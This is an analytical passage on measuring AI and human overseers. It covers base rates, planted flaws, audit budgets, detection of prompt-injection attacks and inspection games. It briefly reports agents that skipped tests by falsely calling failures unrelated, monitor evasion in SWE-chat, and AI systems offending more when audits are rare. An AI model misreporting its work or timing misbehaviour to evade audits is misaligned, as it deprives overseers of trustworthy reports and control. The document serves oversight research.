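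Diagnostic accuracy can also vary with prevalence even when a machine that never adapts reads the results, because the patients differ. A specialist clinic, where the disease is common, tends to see more advanced cases, which are easier to detect. Its patients without the disease often have similar symptoms, which makes them harder to clear. The same test can therefore have higher recall and a higher false-alarm rate in the clinic than in a screening programme. Similarly, an enriched oversight test can contain flaws that are easier to detect, and sound work that is harder to clear, than those found in real use.

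### Do the planted flaws resemble real ones?

This assumption is hard to check because few real cases have reliable labels. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted the lack of public data on real incidents in realistic agent tasks and released MALT, a set of 10,919 labelled transcripts. Some of the misbehaviour in it arose naturally, and some was prompted by researchers. An experimenter can compare an overseer's recall on the two kinds, and a large gap would be a reason not to reweight results from prompted cases.

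Abbasi and colleagues found that planted attacks can contain accidental clues. Their main benchmark, AgentDrift, consists of runs written by an AI model. A detector that read the full text of the runs was almost perfect, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.999. One clue was the string "2026", which occurred in 74% of the benign training runs but in under 5% of the attacked ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, the same detector scored 0.520, about the same as guessing. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better.

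The two benchmarks differ in many ways, including their tools and their definition of an attack, so the planted attacks may not be the only cause of the failure. A separate experiment shows how fragile these clues are. In AgentDrift, attacked runs tend to contain shorter tool outputs. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the output carrying each attack, a simpler detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%.

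Real misbehaviour is also more ambiguous than most planted flaws. Transluce found that agents often skipped tests by claiming that the failures were unrelated to their work. The agents seldom checked whether this was true, and the record they left didn't show either way. Some users seemed content for the agent to skip the usual process. Omissions, such as never launching a required review, were harder to spot than actions because the judge had to read the whole transcript. An overseer who is good at catching blatant planted sabotage could still miss many of these cases.

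Reweighting can correct for a test's mix of flaws, but only if the test covers every important kind. In SWE-chat, about 13% of the monitor evasion was severe. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a recall of 70%, and reweighting to the SWE-chat mix would lower that to about 55%.

### Do the clean tasks resemble real clean work?

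When flaws are rare, nearly all the work is clean, so small differences in the clean tasks can change precision a lot. AgentDrift contains ordinary benign runs and "hard negatives", clean runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors caught 77% of attacks and had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879. It wrongly flagged 11.8% of the benign runs and 38.7% of the hard negatives:

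| Clean runs in the test | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% benign, 27% hard | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Moving from all-benign to all-hard runs reduced precision as much as lowering the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would. The detector also flagged 21.8% of runs in which an attack failed to hijack the agent. These runs may or may not count as clean, depending on the definition of a flaw, but a designer who leaves them out of the test implicitly assumes that failed attacks never occur in real use.

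The same problem affects a monitor trained on neither benchmark. AlignmentCheck is a published prompt for having an AI model judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% of the hijacked runs in AgentDojo and 87% of those in AgentDrift. But it flagged only 3.8% of clean runs in AgentDojo, compared with 31.3% in AgentDrift, so its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift. The 32% estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 20% to 59%, because AgentDojo had only 392 clean runs. Even so, the choice of clean runs affects precision here more than any plausible error in recall.

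Few researchers examine these problems. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of similar detectors and found that none varied the share of attacks or anomalies in the test set. In the test sets that mixed both classes, that share ranged from 16% to 86%.

Real work is the best source of clean tasks, but someone has to establish that it is clean. Wolfe notes that it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a normal chest X-ray contains nothing suspicious. Checking only the tasks that the overseer flags takes less effort. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 real tasks are flawed, and that the overseer has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. The overseer flags about 65 tasks, and a careful check would find that 16 of them are flawed. This measures precision directly, without reweighting. Measuring recall still requires planted flaws, because nobody looks for the four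 flaws among the 935 tasks that the overseer accepted.

### Making real use more like the test

An organisation can raise the rate of flaws that overseers see at work by adding planted ones to their queue, instead of lowering the rate in the test. Chen and Howe tested a version of this for breast screening, where two radiologists often read each image. They proposed using one reader and spending the time saved on *catch trials*, which are extra images that always contain a target.

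Chen and Howe had students search for targets in simulated images. In the double-reading condition, 4% of the images had a target, two people viewed each image, and a third settled disagreements. In the catch-trial condition, one person viewed each image, and the added catch trials raised the overall share with a target to 44%. The students knew about the catch trials and received feedback on them. Chen and Howe scored only the ordinary images.

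In the first experiment, where the target was a letter T, catch trials probably raised both hits and false alarms. A resampling analysis gave odds of only about 3 to 1 that d′ had improved. With catch trials, people also took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was empty, instead of 13.5.

The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ showed no sign of improving. Chen and Howe concluded that the method did not merit a clinical trial.

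The participants weren't radiologists, and each experiment had only 14 initial viewers. The procedures also differed in more than base rate, because double reading required two of three people to agree, while the catch-trial procedure required the viewer and either of two reviewers to agree. Still, the results suggest that planted flaws in the queue mostly make people more willing to flag work. That could be worthwhile where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but it doesn't replace a second reader when the goal is to tell flawed work from clean work.

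### Combining several rates in one study

A study can use one block of tasks with many flaws to measure performance precisely, and another with few flaws to see whether the overseer behaves differently. The second block is useful despite having few flaws, because changes in behaviour also show up on clean tasks. If overseers spend less time on clean tasks and raise fewer false alarms when flaws are rare, they are probably also missing a larger share of the flaws.

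Suppose that overseers catch 80 of 100 flaws in the enriched block and wrongly flag 10 of 100 clean tasks, which gives a d′ of 2.12. In a second block of 400 tasks, only eight are flawed, and the overseers wrongly flag 12 of the 392 clean ones, or 3.1%. If d′ has not changed, the lower false-alarm rate implies that recall has fallen to about 60%:

| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 2% rate |
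|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the enriched block alone | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| Using false alarms from the rare-flaw block | 60% | 3.1% | 29% |

Simple reweighting would have overstated both how often these overseers catch flaws and how often they raise false alarms. The eight flaws provide a rough check on the assumption about d′. Five catches would fit a recall of 60%, though they would not rule out 80%. If the overseers caught only one, d′ has probably fallen as well, because at 60% recall they would catch one or fewer less than 1% of the time.

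The order of the blocks matters. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained targets. Ten bursts of 40 images, half with targets and all with feedback, interrupted the search. The bursts kept misses of the rare targets from rising but led to more false alarms. According to Chen and Howe, the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

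An enriched block that comes first could therefore hide the change the rare-flaw block is meant to detect. Waiting for the effect to fade may take a long time, since three dozen code reviews at 15 minutes each take nine hours. Putting the rare-flaw block first avoids this carryover but gives people practice before the enriched block. Assigning different people to each rate avoids both problems but needs more participants.

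By testing several base rates, the experimenter can measure how steeply the criterion rises as flaws become rarer. In the standard model, the best criterion rises in a straight line with the log odds against a flaw. Real people may follow a flatter line, as Peltier and Becker's students did between 50% and 10%. If their criterion kept following that line and d′ stayed the same, they would find only about 20% of targets at a base rate of 1%, half the share they found at 10%. This is little more than a guess, because a straight line fits any two points. Testing a third rate, such as 3%, would show whether the line bends.

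For human overseers, the most realistic rare-flaw block is their ordinary work, with planted flaws added slowly, as in the mammogram experiment. A team that reviews 2,000 code changes a month could receive ten planted flaws a month, which would raise the flaw rate it sees by only half a percentage point and supply 100 flaws in ten months. The team would have to agree, and someone would have to make sure no planted flaw reached users.

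For AI overseers that judge each task separately, the experimenter can instead repeat the enriched tasks under different stated flaw rates and reweight the results for each rate. An AI overseer that remembers earlier tasks may adapt as a person does, so it needs to be tested on the full sequence with rare flaws.

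## How does the base rate change conclusions about an audit budget?

An organisation that can't fully check all its work often uses a cheap monitor, usually an AI model, to give each task a suspicion score. People or a stronger model then fully check the tasks with the highest scores, up to the audit budget (b), and the rest are accepted without a full check. With 1,000 tasks and a budget of 5%, 50 tasks get a full check.

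With a fixed audit budget, the workload stays steady and recall varies with the base rate, whereas a fixed criterion keeps recall steady and lets the workload vary. In *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), for example, a cheap screening model passes suspect AI-written work on to a more expensive reviewer. With a fixed criterion that gives 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, a screener like this would pass on 42.5% of the work at a base rate of 50% and 5.8% at a base rate of 1%.

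### Two ceilings

Out of N tasks, πN are flawed and bN get a full check. The checks can't find more flawed tasks than exist, and each check can find at most one. The number found is therefore at most the smaller of πN and bN. Dividing by the number of flawed tasks gives a ceiling on recall, and dividing by the number of checks gives a ceiling on how productive the audits are:

recall ≤ min(1, b/π)

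share of audits that find a flaw ≤ min(1, π/b)

The base rate limits what even a perfect monitor can achieve with a fixed audit budget. If 5% of tasks are audited and half of all tasks are flawed, recall can't exceed 10%. If 1% are flawed, at most one audit in five can find a flaw.

In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) call the first limit the "budget ceiling". They planted anomalies in four companies' accounts and asked what an auditor would find by reviewing the 100 most suspicious postings. On the largest ledger, three detectors each put about 98 anomalies in their top 100. But the ledger held 4,200 anomalies, so the auditor would have seen only 2.3% of them, and even a perfect detector could have shown only 2.4%. On the smallest ledger, a planting rate of 0.5% gave only about 17 anomalies, so at least 83 of the 100 reviews would have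 found nothing. A rate of 3% gave about 104, enough to fill the list. Gronewald and colleagues point out that hits therefore rise with the rate partly because there are more anomalies to find.

### A 5% budget and a monitor with a d′ of 2

Suppose the monitor has a d′ of 2, so that a random flawed task looks more suspicious than a random clean one 92% of the time. The budget determines the cutoff c, which has to satisfy

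πΦ(1 − c) + (1 − π)Φ(−1 − c) = b

At a base rate of 1%, the cutoff is 0.70. About six flawed tasks and 44 clean ones out of 1,000 lie above it, which uses up the 50 checks. The next table assumes that a full check always detects a flaw if there is one.

| Base rate | Recall | Ceiling on recall | Audits that find a flaw | Ceiling on that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.9% | 10% | 99.5% | 100% |
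| 10% | 39.5% | 50% | 79% | 100% |
| 1% | 61.7% | 100% | 12.3% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 63.7% | 100% | 1.3% | 2% |

A test with many flaws therefore understates the share of flaws the budget catches and overstates how often an audit finds one. Someone who ran this monitor on a balanced test would conclude that a 5% budget misses nine flaws in ten, and that catching 62% of them would require checking a third of all tasks. At a base rate of 1%, the 5% budget catches 62% of flaws.

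The balanced test would also make further audits look too attractive. In that test, doubling the budget to 10% doubles recall, and 98% of the extra audits find a flaw. At a base rate of 1%, the same increase raises recall from 62% to 75%, and only one extra audit in 37 finds a flaw. Whether those extra audits are worthwhile depends on the break-even threshold for checking derived earlier.

A balanced test with a small budget also cannot distinguish a good monitor from a poor one, because the budget limits the share of flaws that either can catch. In the balanced test, a monitor with a d′ of 1 would catch 9% of flaws and one with a d′ of 3 would catch 10%. At a base rate of 1%, they would catch 25% and 90%.

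The remedy is to take the cutoff from real work instead of from the test. The designer runs the monitor on a sample of ordinary tasks, finds the score that only the top 5% exceed, and counts how many of the test's flawed tasks score higher. Drug researchers face a similar problem when they rank molecules by how likely each is to act on a target. They divide the share of active molecules near the top of the list by the share in the whole set. If half the set is active, this ratio can't exceed 2, however good the ranking. *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening* (2024) likewise proposes comparing how often active molecules and randomly chosen ones score above the cutoff, so that the result doesn't depend on the share of active molecules in the test set.

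*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a simpler version. It reports how much harmful agent behaviour a monitor catches while flagging less than 10% of harmless runs, and it avoids F1 because misuse is rare in the real world but not in the benchmark. AI control experiments, which test safeguards for AI systems that might deliberately work against their overseers, often fix an audit budget in a similar way. Limiting false alarms is nearly the same as limiting audits when flaws are much rarer than audits. In the example, a 5% budget allows a false-alarm rate of 4.4% at a base rate of 1%, but only 1.2% at a base rate of 10%, because flawed tasks then take up most of the checks.

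In the table, lowering the base rate from 1% to 0.1% barely changes recall, but each audit finds a tenth as many flaws on average. So a designer who is unsure of the deployment rate and knows only that flaws are clearly rarer than audits can estimate fairly confidently what share of flaws the budget will catch, but not how many hours of checking each catch will take.

### Per flaw, per task or per deployment

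At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 tasks contain ten flaws, and the monitor in the example has a 62% chance of catching each one. If the catches are independent, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.62¹⁰, or 0.8%. The next table covers a deployment of 1,000 tasks with 50 audits and exactly the stated number of flaws.

| | 500 flaws | 100 flaws | 10 flaws | 1 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per flaw: share caught | 10% | 39% | 62% | 64% |
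| Per task: share that go through flawed | 45% | 6.1% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Per deployment: chance that no flaw slips through | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Per deployment: chance of catching at least one | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | Over 99.9% | 64% |

With ten flaws, the organisation could truthfully say that its audits catch most flaws, that 99.6% of its work is sound after auditing, or that a flaw is almost certain to get through. The right figure depends on the kind of harm a flaw could do. If each flaw does a little damage, such as a slightly wrong payment, the damage adds up, and the per-task figure describes it best. If a single flaw could be catastrophic, only the chance that none gets through matters. But if one proven case would be enough to withdraw an AI system, the chance of catching at least one is the better measure, provided the audit catches it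 before serious harm occurs.

Aiming for a deployment with no escaped flaws requires a much larger audit budget. For an even chance of catching all ten flaws, the monitor needs 93% recall, which requires a 31% budget. A 95% chance requires 99.5% recall and a 72% budget.

Figures per deployment also depend on the number of tasks in the deployment. At a base rate of 0.1%, the chance that every flaw is caught is 64% for 1,000 tasks containing one flaw, but about 1% for 10,000 tasks containing ten. Comparing two systems by this measure makes sense only over the same number of tasks.

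This result depends on the independence assumption. If all ten flaws come from the same mistake and look alike to the monitor, it may catch all or none, and the chance that none slips through could be as high as 62%. A monitor can also miss one kind of flaw while reliably catching another. Three of the detectors tested by Gronewald and colleagues each put 98 anomalies in their top 100, but on average at least 95.8 of these were postings to accounts that nobody had used before. An auditor working through those lists would have learned almost nothing about the other four kinds of anomaly. On a public ledger, feeding an auditor's verdicts back into another detector raised its hits from 40 to 68 per 100 reviews, but the number of kinds of anomaly it found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight.

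### What limited review achieves in practice

Two AI systems with nearly the same error rate can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated its confidence, and cases below a cutoff went to a human reviewer. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify as 76% reliable, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

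Those are large amounts of review for a gain of less than four points, mostly because the method is cautious. Chatrath and colleagues chose each cutoff to reach an estimated 81% on half of the cases, then required the lower confidence bound on the other half to be at least 76%. By their formula, picking cases at random would have required reviewing about 48% of them to reach 81%, so using GPT-5.4's confidence saved surprisingly little review. The comparison also depends on the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate and Qwen ranked its cases better, yet Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9%, because Qwen's lowest usable cutoff overshot the target by 11 points.

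The calculation assumes that 90% of reviewed cases end up right. That assumption works when a quarter of the answers are wrong, but it would remove most of the benefit of auditing when flaws are rare. In the worked example with a 1% base rate, 12.3% of the audited tasks are flawed before the check, or about six in 50. If 10% were wrong afterwards, five would be flawed, so 50 audits would remove about one flaw on balance instead of six. Reviewers probably don't spoil sound work that often, but when flaws are rare, a budget calculation also needs a measured error rate for the full check.

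When errors are common, an organisation has to review many tasks even if a perfect ranking puts every flawed one first. To reduce the share of flawed work from π to a tolerable level e, it has to check at least π − e of the tasks. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) reports the share of patients clinicians had to review before the error in an AI model's judgements about changes of treatment fell to 5%. The share was 81.9% when patients were chosen at random, 62.2% when they were ranked by the model's own confidence, and 44.6% with the study's ranking method. A perfect ranking would still have required reviewing 29.8%.

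*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated limited review of applications for US food assistance. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits themselves if payment errors reach 6% of the money they pay out. In one version, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and staff search the riskiest for errors. In another, an AI system also points staff to specific discrepancies. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, risk ranking alone brought 25 below the threshold, and adding the AI system brought 26 below it. Where both versions succeeded, risk ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

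Much of that saving follows from the assumptions. Checking an AI flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. The simulation also assumes that 80% of AI flags are correct in every state and for every kind of error. If the system had a fixed false-alarm rate, that share would be lower where errors are rarer, as the precision formula implies. Staff spend about 8 minutes per corrected error when 80% of flags are correct, but would spend about 31 if only 20% were. The study's nine sensitivity analyses don't vary this share directly, though some make each flag slower to check, which has a similar effect.

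Success in this simulation means reducing error dollars to below 6% of benefit dollars, so a method with good recall can still fail. In Washington, D.C., the combined method eliminated 55% of the error dollars, but the city needed to eliminate 57%. Elsewhere, a smaller reduction was enough.

### Charging for each intervention

A designer can deduct points for each check instead of capping the number of checks. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), Canale and Soulis had AI supervisors watch other AI agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it, with at most one replacement per run. The experimenters then restored the exact state before the replaced action and let the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. The supervisor's score was the difference in success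 rates, in percentage points, minus 5 points for each intervention, whether or not the run was going to fail.

Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure, a base rate of 71%. At that rate, false alarms hardly affect the scores. GPT-6 Luna intervened in eight of the 25 runs that would have succeeded and still scored above GPT-6.1 Sol, which intervened in three. Canale and Soulis tried penalties of 0, 5, 10 and 20 points, and the supervisors ranked in the same order each time.

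Changing the base rate does change the order. Reweighting their published averages gives:

| Supervisor | False alarms | Net score at 71% | Net score at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 25 | +29.1 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 of 25 | +27.5 | +0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 | +0.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8 of 25 | +19.7 | −0.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 of 25 | +18.1 | −0.3 |

Below a base rate of about 8%, GPT-6.1 Sol scores higher than GPT-6 Luna, and at 1% having no supervisor would be better than having either. The scores in the right-hand column are uncertain because they depend almost entirely on 25 successful runs. Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores there also include a gain of 0.8 points from interventions in runs that were already succeeding, and that gain could easily be due to chance. Without it, Gemini would score about zero and DeepSeek would score below zero.

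### When the overseen party chooses how often to offend

The base rate can depend partly on the audit budget when flaws are deliberate. A person who is tempted to cheat, or an AI system that pursues a goal of its own, may misbehave more often when audits are rare. Honest mistakes don't become rarer because someone might check, so for them it is reasonable to treat the base rate as independent of the budget, as we have so far.

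Game theorists study this as the *inspection game*. In the simplest version, which Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) describe in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, an inspector decides whether to inspect and another party decides whether to offend. If the inspector always inspected, nobody would offend and the inspections would be wasted. If the inspector never inspected, everyone would offend. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for both to act at random, at rates that leave the other side with nothing to gain by changing:

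offence rate = cost of an inspection / loss it prevents

inspection rate = gain from an offence / penalty if caught

If an inspection takes 30 minutes and catching an offence saves 50 hours, the equilibrium offence rate is 1%. At a lower rate, inspections would take more time than they save, so the inspector would inspect less and offences would become more common. If the penalty is 20 times the gain from offending, the inspector inspects 5% of the time.

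The offence rate does not depend on the penalty. Ishikawa and Fontanari call this the game's central paradox. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate to 2.5% and leaves offences at 1%. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the offence rate, while making inspections less reliable raises it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out a more general game in which an inspection catches an offender only with some probability. If that probability were 80% in the example, the equilibrium offence rate would rise to 1.25%.

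Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that penalties do matter in finite populations. In their simulations, inspectors and citizens copy others who did better, and the offence rate swings around the equilibrium until chance eliminates one strategy. Crime usually died out when penalties were either high or barely larger than the gain from offending, and intermediate penalties were the least effective at eliminating it. This result assumes that people only ever copy each other, so nobody can start offending again once everyone has stopped. The swings are easier to apply to auditing, where an organisation that cuts its budget after measuring a low offence rate may be removing the audits that kept the rate low.

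An inspector with a fixed budget faces a further problem, because the other party may be able to track how many inspections remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, a model that researchers have used for arms control. Once the last inspection is gone, the other party can offend freely. But if the inspector can commit in advance to a random schedule, the other party does best to act legally as long as any inspections remain. Reviewers who use up their audit budget in the first week of each month lose this advantage.

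The same audit budget deters more when a monitor ranks the tasks, because an offender's chance of being caught is then the monitor's recall rather than the share of tasks audited. With random audits of 5% of tasks, the expected penalty exceeds the gain from offending if the penalty is more than 20 times the gain. With the monitor from the worked example and an offence rate of 1%, recall is 62%, so a penalty of about 1.6 times the gain is enough.

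But the ceiling on recall applies here too. Suppose many people decide separately whether to offend, and the penalty is five times the gain, so offending is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 20%. While offences are rare, that chance is about 62% and nobody has a reason to start. If more than about 24% of tasks are already offences, 50 audits per 1,000 tasks catch too small a share of them to keep the chance above 20%. The same budget can therefore keep offences rare but fail to reduce them once they are common. A test with a fixed share of planted flaws can measure the monitor's recall at either rate, but it can't show which rate the budget would produce.
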